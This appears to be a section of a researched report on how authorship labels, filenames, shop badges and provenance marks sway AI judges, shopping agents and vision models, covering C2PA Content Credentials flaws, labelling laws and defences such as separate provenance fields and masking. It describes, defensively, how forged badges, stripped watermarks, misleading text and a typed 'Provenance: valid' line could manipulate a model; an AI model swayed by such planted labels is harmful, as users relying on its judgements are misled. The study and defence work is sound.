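AI judges might also favour their own work. This is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model may recognise its own style or may have written the better answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having models select items instead of writing text. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 sets by picking 20 items from a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. The same models then scored the sets on a 7-point scale.

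Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own sets. Most of this difference arose because some models chose better sets, which nearly every judge scored highly. After the researchers adjusted for this and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the remaining judges showed no preference for their own sets.

The second experiment used pairs of sets that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one by another model. The judge then saw each set twice, labeled once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Sets averaged about 4.9 with the first label and about 4.5 with the second, while the real source made a difference of at most 0.02. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, so their apparent preference for their own work depended almost entirely on the label.

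An older study, Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), found an effect in the opposite direction. Four models rated their agreement with 4,800 statements on political and social topics, each shown under ten descriptions of its source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Three of the four gave lower agreement ratings to statements described as their own writing. The two results may not conflict. Agreement without a label was already above 90% for nearly every pairing of models, so a label could lower it much more than raise it. Rating agreement with a claim is also a different task from rating quality.

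The largest effects in that study came from nationality. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement for all four models. The drop was largest for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, at about 6% overall and 24% on politics and international relations. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". It explained that someone from China should support the official position. On the war in Gaza, the Chinese label slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement.

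### A name in the filename

These labels were all fairly prominent. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested a much less prominent one, the filename. He used four documents of his own: a piece on junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, an exam answer and part of a book. Three current models scored the writing from 0 to 10 under six filenames, such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". Each combination ran 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all.

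| Judge | AI name, compared with no name or "Sergey" | Judge's own name, compared with rival AIs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | +0.05 |

These differences are all statistically clear, but they are small and vary in direction. Claude gave higher scores to human writing labeled with an AI's name. Two of the three judges scored text slightly lower when it carried their own name than when it carried a rival's, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found for the "own" label.

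The effect on a single document can also be much larger than the average. Claude's own name lowered the book extract's score by 0.56 points and the chess piece's by 0.49, but raised the exam answer's by 0.75. These changes nearly cancel, so the average is −0.10. With only four documents, we can't say which features of a text make a name help or hurt.

How the file reaches the judge also seems to matter. The service Popov used stripped the filenames, so he put them into the prompt as text. In a small check with Claude and the exam answer, the score was 3.56 without a name and 4.25 with Claude's name. When he uploaded real files instead, the scores were 4.77 and 4.49, so adding the name lowered the score rather than raising it. He then repeated the main experiment with 90 AI-written texts. The judges showed some preference for their own name or work, but there was still a bias that varied with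 the document.

Several things could explain why labels mattered so much more in the literary test. Newer models may be less easily led, and "from Claude" in a filename doesn't clearly identify the text's author. The form of the question probably contributes too. If a judge rates two passages at 6.0 and 6.1, taking 0.2 points off the second barely changes its rating but reverses a forced choice between them. Labels should therefore do the most damage in rankings and competitions between works of similar quality, where people often use AI judges.

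### A shop with random badges

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a test store called ACES to find out what drives shopping agents' choices. An agent opens a page with eight products in two rows of four, receives a screenshot, and must buy one. Its only instruction is to buy a good stapler, toothpaste or other item for a typical person. The products come from Amazon and cover eight categories.

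For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a scarcity notice such as "Only 3 Remaining".

They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. Each product on the page gets a utility U, which adds up the contributions of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is

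P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

with the sum over all eight products. If a tag adds β to a product's utility, it multiplies the odds of that product by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, "Overall Pick" has β = 1.06, and exp(1.06) is about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The tag makes them 2.9 to 9, or 24.3%.

The next table gives the chance of selection for a product that would have a 10% chance without any tag. The figures for the scarcity notice follow from the paper's coefficients.

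| Tag | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Overall Pick | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Only a few remaining | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

"Overall Pick" at least nearly doubled the chance that each agent would choose a product, and more than quadrupled it for Gemini. "Sponsored" reduced the chance by a small but statistically clear amount for all three. The scarcity notice had a clear effect only on Gemini, making it less likely to choose the product.

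Advertising to these agents may still be worth the money, because sponsorship usually buys a better position, and position mattered a great deal. For Claude, moving from the bottom row to the top added 1.22 to a product's utility, while the sponsored tag subtracted 0.14. Together they would raise a 10% chance of being chosen to about 25%. For Gemini, the two effects nearly cancel, so the chance would rise only from 10% to about 11%.

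The agents saw these badges in screenshots. When Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain-text list of products, the agents still favoured "Overall Pick" and avoided "Sponsored". In such a list a badge is a data field marked true or false, so the agents must have been responding to its meaning.

These numbers come from the paper's October 2025 version, and its models are no longer current. A later poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, also called *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It reports effects in the same directions, with a sponsored tag lowering the chance of selection and a platform's endorsement raising it significantly. The exact sizes of the effects are probably different for newer models. In the original study, when Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the row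 the model chose from most often changed from the bottom to the top.

### What a badge is worth

The choice model also makes it possible to express a badge in money. Multiplying a price by m changes a product's utility by β(price) × ln m, where β(price) is negative. The badge and the higher price cancel out when

m = exp(β(badge) / −β(price))

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, the seller of a product with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge about 92% more and sell as many as without the badge (exp(1.060 / 1.623) ≈ 1.92). The same calculation gives 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These premiums are rough, because the researchers kept their price changes modest enough to leave the market recognisable, and a doubling may lie outside the range they tested.

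The badge's effect looks much smaller when measured against customer ratings. Dividing its coefficient by the one for ratings shows that the badge helped a product as much as an extra 0.22 stars with Claude, 0.10 with GPT-4.1 and 0.35 with Gemini. Both measures are correct, because small differences in stars strongly affected the agents' choices. An extra 0.1 stars alone raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 15% and 20%.

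A customer can reduce the badge's influence without mentioning the badge. When the researchers told agents to ignore position and put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and gave "Overall Pick" less weight. They still preferred certain positions, as they did when the prompt told them only to ignore position.

### Is a badge evidence of quality?

In a real shop, badges usually go to products that already sell well or have good reviews. If badged products sell more, the badge may be the cause, or the products may just be better. ACES assigned badges at random, so a poor stapler was as likely to get "Overall Pick" as a good one, and the extra purchases must come from the badge.

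But the same step also removes any link between badges and quality, so an agent in ACES could not improve its purchases by following them. The agent had no way of knowing this, because it saw a single page that looked like an ordinary shop, where an endorsement from the platform may well mean something. The skin-cancer classifier was in much the same position when it was tested on pictures in which every lesion had ink. ACES therefore measures how strongly agents respond to a badge, but can't show that responding is a mistake.

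*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, which describes a separate shopping experiment, is less careful about what it counts as bias. The experiment varied prices, ratings and psychological nudges, and agents' choices shifted substantially. The paper calls the agents strongly biased. That may be right for nudges that give no information about the product, but a buyer would want an agent to respond to prices and ratings.

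Whether an agent gives a badge too much weight depends on how much information the badge adds to the rest of the page. Suppose a platform awards "Overall Pick" for low return rates, which customers can't see, and that 10% of ordinary staplers are faulty and worth nothing, compared with 5% of badged ones. A badged stapler is then worth about 6% more (0.95/0.90), far less than the 65% to 138% that the agents' choices imply.

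If the platform awards the badge for high ratings and low prices, the badge adds no information, since both are already on the page. An agent that rewards the rating and then the badge counts the same evidence twice. If the platform gives the badge to products on which it earns a higher commission, following the badge could leave the customer worse off. An agent can't tell from the words "Overall Pick" which criteria the platform used.

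"Sponsored" is easier to interpret, because it means that somebody paid. It's less clear whether sponsored products are worse. Sellers might advertise products that don't sell without advertising, or they might advertise their best ones, and we can't learn which from an experiment with random tags.

To find out whether agents use badges well, researchers would need a store where they know each product's quality from something the page doesn't show, such as laboratory tests. They could give the badge to better products in some runs and to random products in others, and state the rule on the page. A sensible agent would follow the badge in the first case and ignore it in the second. For authorship labels, the literary experiment comes closest to this test, because its blind condition provides a measure of quality independent of the label. The AI models in that experiment followed the label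 even though it didn't indicate quality.

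## Content Credentials and labelling laws

An agent that sees an "Overall Pick" badge on a shop page can't find out why the shop awarded it. Content Credentials are supposed to avoid this problem. When a website displays the Content Credentials badge on a photograph, the image file should contain a signed record that software can check. But software needs the file to check the record, and an AI model often receives only a screenshot in which the badge is part of the picture.

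### How a credential works

The specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group in which Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon take part. It calls the signed record a manifest. A camera or editing program makes one in four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might give the time of capture, and another might state that a camera took the picture or that an AI model generated it.
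2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if the data changes, and stores this as another assertion. The hash binds the manifest to that particular file.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in one document, the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate. In the certificate, a recognised authority confirms who holds the key, for example a camera maker.

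If H is the hash function, F the protected part of the file and a₁ to aₙ the assertions, one of which contains h, then

h = H(F)

claim = [H(a₁), …, H(aₙ)]

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

The hash in the manifest can't cover the whole file, because the manifest is usually stored inside the file and can't contain a hash of itself. The signing program can leave out other parts too.

A validator, the software that checks a credential, first checks the signature with the signer's public key and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities. Then it recalculates the hashes. If someone has changed one pixel, h no longer matches. A forger could store the new h, but this changes an assertion and therefore the claim, and only the holder of the signer's private key can sign the new claim in the signer's name. The forger could also replace the manifest with one signed with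 another key, but then the certificate would name a different signer.

Certificates expire, so a manifest can include a timestamp from a trusted authority, which shows that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. Google says Pixel 10 phones can create trusted timestamps themselves, even offline.

A website or app that supports the standard can display a small "CR" badge, which viewers can click to see a summary of the record. The badge means only that a record exists, so it can appear on an untouched press photograph or on a picture made entirely by AI.

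### One photograph, from camera to screenshot

Suppose a reporter photographs a flooded street with a Pixel 10. The Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, describes this phone in *Raising the bar for trust* as the first device to meet the standard's strictest requirements for capturing and signing pictures. The photograph then goes through five stages.

| Stage | Signed record | "CR" badge |
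|---|---|---|
| The phone saves the photograph | Present and valid | None |
| An editor crops it with a program that supports the standard | The program adds a second manifest that refers to the first | None |
| A news site publishes it | Survives only if the site's software preserves it | The page can draw one over the picture |
| A reader takes a screenshot | Gone | Now part of the pixels |
| The reader uploads the screenshot to a chatbot | Gone | The model receives it with the rest of the picture |

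An image can lose its Content Credentials manifest before anyone takes a screenshot of it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI-generated images come to serve as evidence, lists re-encoding by platforms and file conversion among the ordinary steps that can strip a manifest. A screenshot always loses it, because the phone or computer creates a new file from what is on the screen. The device could sign the new file, but that signature would only cover the screenshot.

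The "CR" badge survives in a screenshot because it is part of the visible image and needs no signature. Anyone could paste the same badge onto an AI-generated image of a flood, and a model could not distinguish it from a real one in a screenshot. To verify the credentials, the model would have to find the original page and check the file there.

The standard includes a partial remedy for lost manifests called a soft binding, which is either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint calculated from the picture's content. Software can use it to look up the manifest in a database, provided that someone stored the manifest there and the watermark or fingerprint is still recognisable.

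A picture from one of Google's generators contains a SynthID watermark in its pixels, which may let a detector identify the picture as AI-generated even from a screenshot. The reporter's photograph normally has no such watermark, so nothing in a screenshot of it shows that a camera took it.

A model that takes the "CR" badge as a sign of authenticity could also be wrong because the badge might be more common on AI-generated pictures than on camera photographs. Suppose 20% of AI-generated pictures and 2% of camera photographs show the badge. Seeing it would then multiply the odds that a picture is AI-generated by ten. These figures are invented, but signed AI content is common. *Introducing Credentio* (Hanna, 2026) reports that Google's code for Content Credentials has handled tens of billions of generated files.

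### What a valid credential proves

Even with the original file and a perfect validator, a credential proves only what a trusted signer recorded about the file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. If the reporter had photographed a computer screen showing an AI-generated flood, the phone could have signed the result as a genuine capture. It would also sign a photograph of a staged scene, and a photograph with a valid signature can still have a false caption.

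A video can be accurately labelled as AI-generated and still make a false claim. Wu and colleagues cite a Chinese case in which someone posted a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The post had an AI-generated label, but the authorities detained the publisher because the claim about the bridge was false.

Golaszewski and colleagues also found that the record itself can be wrong. They describe their work, which covers versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification, as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They consider the underlying cryptography sound but say the specification combines its parts badly.

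The most serious problem is stolen or misused keys. The owner of such a key should revoke its certificate, but the specification doesn't require validators to check for revocation. Adam Horshack had shown how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the researchers tested such an image months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Verifieddit, another approved validator, reported it as invalid, but neither validator mentioned the revocation.

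The second problem is that the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore replace the timestamp, and validators will display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement should normally make a picture look newer than it is, which would help someone pass off a photo of last year's flood as one taken today.

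The third is the part of the file that the hash leaves out. The Pixel 10 Pro put a photograph's location in this unprotected area. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one picture, and the validator Proofmode Verify displayed the false location without detecting the edit.

Genuine records can also fail validation. A picture that Arizona's Secretary of State had signed in a pilot project passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. American rules require officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a signature that fails after 12 months is of little use for those records.

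C2PA had reasons for some of these choices. Leaving the location out of the hash lets a photographer remove it later without breaking the signature, which could protect a source. Checking whether a certificate has been revoked can also expose what a viewer is looking at, because the only method the specification allows is to query a server about that one certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that validators could instead download a list of revoked certificates, which offers better privacy but which the specification forbids. They also propose additional signatures that would allow the location to be removed but not altered without detection.

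Their main finding is that C2PA fails all five security goals, but the specification claims only two of them, that validators can detect tampering with the credential and changes to the protected part of the file. The researchers added the other three, such as agreement between validators. The false location therefore doesn't violate either of the specification's claims, though a user who reads it in a validator has no reason to know that. The missing revocation check is worse, because an attacker with a compromised key can also defeat the two claimed protections.

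According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. They still consider C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

These weaknesses matter for AI products that pass on a validator's result. If two chatbots use different validators, one could tell a user that a photograph's signature is valid while the other says it isn't, even though both relayed their validator's result correctly.

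### Which AI products check an uploaded file

Google has gone furthest. Its Gemini app could already check images, video and audio for SynthID, and at its developer conference in May 2026 Google announced that the app would also check Content Credentials. Particle.news' *Google Expands SynthID Watermarks and C2PA Checks Into Search* reports that SynthID checks reached Google Search at the same time, through Lens, AI Mode and Circle to Search, with Chrome to follow. OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs also said they would adopt SynthID, so a SynthID check should eventually cover content from several companies.

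Wu and colleagues note that OpenAI presents the results of its checking page only as signals of origin, not as a judgement on whether the content is true.

Anthropic promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to watermark the text Claude generates, add signed metadata to generated files where the format supports it, and help others detect these marks. Checking a user's uploaded photograph for signed metadata is a separate task. Claude receives images without their metadata, so a developer who wants this check has to run it before the image reaches the model.

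Checking credentials became easier in August 2026, when Google released the code behind its own products as a free library, Credentio. Developers can use it to verify credentials inside their own apps without sending files to Google's servers, according to Search Engine Journal. A newsroom could run it on every incoming photograph and give a VLM the result as text. The model would have to rely on that text, but the newsroom would control where it came from.

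These checks are most useful when they find a signal. Wu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which Google's watermark detector helped to debunk a hoax photograph of a hospitalised American senator. When a detector finds nothing, the picture could be a camera photograph, the output of a generator that adds no watermark, or a copy that has lost its mark. Someone may have removed the mark on purpose. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a method presented at a security conference in August 2026 that strips invisible watermarks from AI-generated images. A chatbot should therefore report "no signal found" rather than "this is real".

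### Would a badge change a model's answer?

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested VLMs on the same picture with and without a "CR" badge or a social network's "AI-generated" icon. Evidence from other marks makes an effect plausible, more so for the icon than for the badge.

Removing the Sora logo from videos left GPT-5 only slightly better than guessing at whether they were AI-generated. A line of text naming an AI editor made models reject most of the authentic medical images they had previously accepted. Models that respond this strongly to a logo or a text field would probably also respond to an "AI-generated" label printed on a picture, since the label states what the Sora logo only implies.

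The effect of "CR" is harder to predict because it depends on whether a model recognises what the letters stand for. Grok could read the word "Sora" but took it for the name of a broadcaster. A model that does recognise the badge might interpret it correctly, or mistake it for a seal of approval or a hint that the picture is AI-generated. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people also often confused the credibility of a provenance record with that of the content.

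The badge may also be too small. A badge 30 pixels wide on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen shrinks to about 23 pixels when the screenshot is resized to 1,456 by 819. That is narrower than one of Claude's 28-pixel patches, and the letters inside the badge are even smaller.

Whether a model receives a platform's label depends on the platform's layout. Ide and colleagues reviewed where three platforms place their labels. YouTube showed the label in the video's description, TikTok under the username or description, and Instagram under the creator's name or inside a menu. A screenshot of a TikTok video could therefore include the label, while a screenshot from Instagram would miss it if it was in a closed menu. A model that receives only the downloaded video gets none of these labels. Wu and colleagues report that YouTube made its labels more prominent in May 2026 and began adding them automatically when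 it detects undisclosed synthetic video.

People often miss these labels too. Ide and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 13 of them blind or with low vision, and had them look at AI-generated posts. Both groups frequently overlooked the platforms' labels and paid more attention to titles and comments. Screen readers, which turn a page into speech, often can't read such labels, which made them even harder for blind participants to notice. An AI agent that uses the same underlying page text instead of screenshots might miss them for the same reason.

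### What the laws require

Labelling laws will affect how often models encounter visible marks. Most attempts at such laws in the United States and the European Union had failed by the start of 2025. Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 legislative documents, of which 36 were rejected bills and 7 were enacted laws. Since then, major rules have taken effect in China and the European Union, and California's law was due to take effect. These rules differ in how much they rely on visible labels.

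| Rule | Visible marks | Hidden marks | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Deepfakes, and some text on matters of public interest | Synthetic audio, images, video and text | August 2, 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Generated content from covered services, and labels added by platforms | File metadata | September 1, 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers must offer users the option | Images, video and audio | August 2, 2026, as amended in 2025 |

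Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format, which need not be visible. The "deployer", the person or organisation that used the system to make a deepfake, must add a clear disclosure to it. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private individual who posts a deepfake for fun doesn't have to label it under this article. An evidently artistic or satirical work still needs a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that doesn't spoil the work. AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

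The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act just before these duties began, giving providers of older systems more time to add machine-readable marks. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems that reached the market before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply, while newer ones had to comply at once. The extension did not apply to visible labels on deepfakes.

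A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published the final version in June 2026 (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon for visible labels, with a temporary version based on the letters "AI" or their equivalent in another language, such as "KI" in German. An icon that looked the same everywhere would be easy for people to learn, but it would also be easy for a model to learn in training and for a forger to copy.

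The EU's rules on hidden marks can have effects far outside Europe. Anthropic, for example, has signed the code and plans to mark output from supported Claude models wherever it offers them. But a VLM can't read hidden marks in a picture, so the law's rules for providers could produce billions of marked files with no visible label.

China's measures rely much more on visible labels. They require an "explicit" label that users can clearly perceive and an "implicit" label in the file's metadata that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must check uploads for this metadata and label the post as AI-generated if they find it. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the content to be AI-generated, platforms must label it as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI generation, they must label it as suspected AI-generated content.

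These three levels are more informative than a single icon if the reader notices the difference between them. A model that responds mainly to the words "AI-generated" could treat a suspected case like a confirmed one.

China's national standard also sets a minimum size for labels. The height of the letters on an image must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side, or 50 pixels on a 1,000 by 1,000 image. Letters that size would be about two of Claude's patches tall, so a model that reads well should have no trouble with them. In a video, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds, so a model that gets only a few frames could miss it. If software divides a one-minute video into eight equal parts and takes the middle frame of each, the first frame comes from 3.75 seconds in, when the label may already be gone.

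The measures let a provider supply content without the explicit label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. The rules also forbid people to maliciously remove, alter or forge labels. Published figures don't show how well the rules work. A Chinese enforcement campaign in 2026 removed more than 5.6 million items and penalised about 49,000 accounts, but Wu and colleagues point out that these totals cover every kind of violation in the campaign.

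California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio they generate. They must also give users the option of a visible disclosure that is hard to remove, so the number of visible labels depends on how many users choose one. Amendments from 2025 extend the law to large platforms and cameras. From 2027, large platforms must let users inspect provenance data in files and may not knowingly strip it. From 2028, new cameras sold in the state must offer to add such data. If platforms comply, the flood photograph's record would be more likely to survive publication, though a screenshot would still lose it.

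### Google makes its visible mark optional

On August 14, 2026, Google announced that users could turn off the visible watermark on images, videos and songs made with Gemini. The setting covers its image generator Nano Banana, its video model Omni and its music model Lyria, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI-generated media* (2026). SynthID and Content Credentials remain in the files.

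The option is unavailable in countries whose laws require a visible mark. Google did not list these countries, but Search Engine Journal found that the help page for Google's video tool Flow already named India, South Korea and Vietnam as places where videos keep the mark. No EU countries were on that list, which is consistent with Article 50, since it requires only machine-readable marks from providers.

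Adobe's help page on watermarks for AI content describes the opposite trend in the industry, a growing shift from relying only on embedded metadata towards adding visible labels as well. Adobe and Google may be responding to different customers, since Adobe's page is about organisations that may have to disclose their use of AI. OpenAI's practice is closer to Google's new one, since ChatGPT's images have no visible watermark (TechRadar, *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark*).

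Google's decision means that whether an AI model can identify a picture's origin depends on which product someone uses. A person who uploads a Nano Banana picture without the visible mark to the Gemini app can still get the right answer from the app's SynthID check. A VLM that receives only the pixels no longer has a visible mark to read. Some of the people who turn the mark off will want to deceive others, so the pictures that keep it will tend to be harmless.

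### Rules written for human readers

In all three laws, visible labels are meant for people, not AI systems. Article 50 requires the information to reach the "natural persons concerned" clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says the requirements help people recognise AI-generated content. China's explicit labels are for users to perceive, and California's visible disclosures must be understandable to a reasonable person.

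Hidden marks are the only part of these laws designed for machines to read. That made sense when software could check a signature but couldn't read a label. VLMs, however, can read the labels meant for people and usually can't read the hidden marks. A company could therefore comply fully with these rules without testing how its label affects a model that summarises a news feed or assesses an insurance claim.

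California's law comes closest to helping such a model. It requires each covered provider to offer a free detection tool that other software can call directly, which an AI agent could use to check a file before answering. Each tool only has to recognise content from that provider's system, so an agent with a picture of unknown origin might have to query several providers' tools.

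## How marks and models could be redesigned

An AI agent can avoid depending on a mark that anyone can draw by calling a detection tool, such as the kind California's law requires, before it answers. Developers can also hide marks from the model or train it differently, and the people who design marks can change them.

| Change | What it would fix | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
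| Check provenance with separate software and give the model the result | Forged badges and logos | Most files have no signed record | Companies run such checks, but their effect on a model's answers is untested |
| Mask marks and compare the answers | Errors caused by irrelevant text | Extra queries, and some lost text that the question needs | Tested on misleading words |
| Train on marked, unmarked and falsely marked examples | Reliance on particular marks | New training data | Tested on video detectors |
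| Change the mark | Hidden content and distraction | Legibility, or resistance to cropping | Tested on commands and misleading words, hardly at all on provenance marks |

### A separate provenance field

When a user uploads a photograph with a "CR" badge and asks whether it is genuine, ordinary software could check the file first. It could then give the VLM a short text field that reads "valid", "invalid" or "absent", with the name of the signer, so the model would no longer have to judge the badge by its looks.

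OpenAI's *Content provenance* describes a service that already gives developers most of this. It takes an image and returns the state of its Content Credentials (trusted, valid, invalid or not present), with the issuer's name if available. It also returns an "outcome", which is "detected" only if OpenAI issued the record and the record lists AI generation. A model given only the outcome couldn't distinguish a photograph with a valid signature from a camera maker from a file with no record, because both get "not detected".

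So a model has to learn what each result means:

| Field | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, with a named signer | The signer vouched for this record, and the protected part of the file has not changed since | Whether the record and the caption are true |
| Invalid | The record failed the check | Whether anyone forged it |
| Absent | Very little | Where the file came from |

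The field needs the signer's name because a record can pass the check even if it credits a human with an AI-generated picture, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out.

An accurate record of an AI edit can still mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, but a crude checker then reports the whole photograph as AI-generated or modified. The study recommends showing where the edit was made, with a thumbnail of the original if possible. A field for a VLM could include the same details.

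Google lists some innocent reasons why a record may be "invalid" in the Gemini app: an editing program didn't update it, the product that signed it isn't on the C2PA's list, or a bug corrupted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a missing record ("absent") as no evidence either way.

Models may not interpret the field this carefully on their own. A wrong "in force" status stopped AI judges from reporting outdated standards they would otherwise have caught, and the word "valid" alone could similarly stop a model from questioning a false caption on a photograph. OpenAI's documentation doesn't report any test of how a model uses these results. A developer could explain in the prompt what the results mean, or train the model on cases such as a correctly signed photograph with a false caption. The developer must also ensure that only the checking software can write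 to the field, because a forger could otherwise type "Provenance: valid" into a document.

It is less clear how much a model should receive. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from signed records, invisible watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these involved a signed record whose hash matched the file. The record was either attached to the file or found through a watermark. They recommend that public tools consider displaying only these high-confidence results. *Origin Lens* (2026), a mobile app, instead checks four kinds of evidence in order of decreasing confidence: signed records, ordinary metadata, invisible watermarks and, if the user agrees, a reverse image search.

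The stricter approach seems safer for a model that might treat every positive result alike, but under it most files will produce no result until signed records become more common.

Young and colleagues also suggest that software could compare a visible mark with the signed record. It would then flag real footage that carries a false Sora logo but has a camera maker's valid signature. This is only a proposal, and it depends on the record surviving until someone checks it.

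This would work often only if more cameras signed their pictures. In *On-Device Watermarking*, Kherraz (2025) proposes a chip that signs the data as soon as it leaves the camera's sensor. He argues that governments can regulate a limited number of hardware makers more easily than every AI model. Any later edit breaks the original signature, so viewers would need an easy way to compare the edited picture with the original. A unique key in each camera could also help a hostile government link a journalist's pictures. Kherraz suggests giving each chip a set of keys to choose from at random, which makes linking harder but not impossible.

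Finally, the field is only as reliable as the validator that fills it in. Golaszewski and colleagues write that the C2PA certifies products based largely on what their makers report, without examining the source code, and recommend independent security audits.

### Masking marks and comparing answers

A developer can also hide a mark and see whether the answer changes. *QuISE* does this for words in a picture. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works with closed commercial models:

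1. The model lists the words it can read in the picture, and text-recognition software locates them.
2. The model picks out the words that might affect its answer to the user's question.
3. Software makes two copies of the picture. In each copy it replaces those words with different ones that are irrelevant to both the question and the picture.
4. The model answers the question for each copy. If the two answers agree, that becomes the final answer. Otherwise the answer to the original picture stands.

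The last step is needed for questions about text. If a user asks what a sign says, the answers should differ because the sign's text differs between the two copies, so the original answer is kept.

The researchers tested the method on 8,558 pairs of questions and pictures with misleading words. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. Across four models, the method corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the words had caused and made about 1% of the correct answers wrong.

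Scores fell more on ordinary pictures in which the model had to read something, where Qwen kept only about 80% of its usual score. Since an answer changes only when both edited copies agree, the two copies must sometimes have led to the same wrong answer. With one edited copy instead of two, Qwen kept 40%. Deleting the words protected models about as well against attacks, but the models kept 37 to 42 points less of their usual score on reading questions.

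The method would work badly for provenance marks if a user asked whether a video was AI-generated. The software would replace the Sora logo because it affects the answer, and so discard the best evidence available. The model would then probably answer "real" for both copies. Shortcut-Aware Visual Commitment, which removes source tags from medical records, has the same weakness when a tag is true.

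For provenance questions, the comparison would make more sense as a warning. If the verdict changes when the logo is removed, the system could tell the user that the verdict depends on the logo, then look for a signed record or an earlier copy of the video. This is a suggestion that no published work has tested.

### Training with true and false marks

Training a model on marked, unmarked and falsely marked examples makes it less likely to learn to rely on the mark as a shortcut. In RobustSora, retraining two detectors this way recovered somewhat less than half of the accuracy they had lost to missing and false logos. This approach may not help with a logo that appears only after training.

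The proportion of videos with a logo in each category also matters. Suppose a training set has 1,000 AI-generated videos and 1,000 real ones. If 500 of each have a logo, the logo doesn't help tell them apart, so a model will probably learn to ignore it. That would be a mistake wherever most logos are genuine. If 500 of the AI-generated videos and only 50 of the real ones have a logo, its presence multiplies the odds that a video is AI-generated by ten, and the model can learn to treat it as strong but fallible evidence.

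To choose the proportions, a developer has to estimate how common false logos will be in the videos the model receives. This is hard because it is unclear how often people add them to real footage.

Switching off the parts of a vision encoder that read text requires no retraining, and it raised the accuracy of complete VLMs on pictures with misleading text. The gains were at most 1.73 percentage points, though Liu, Ye and colleagues call them substantial.

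### Text in images as data

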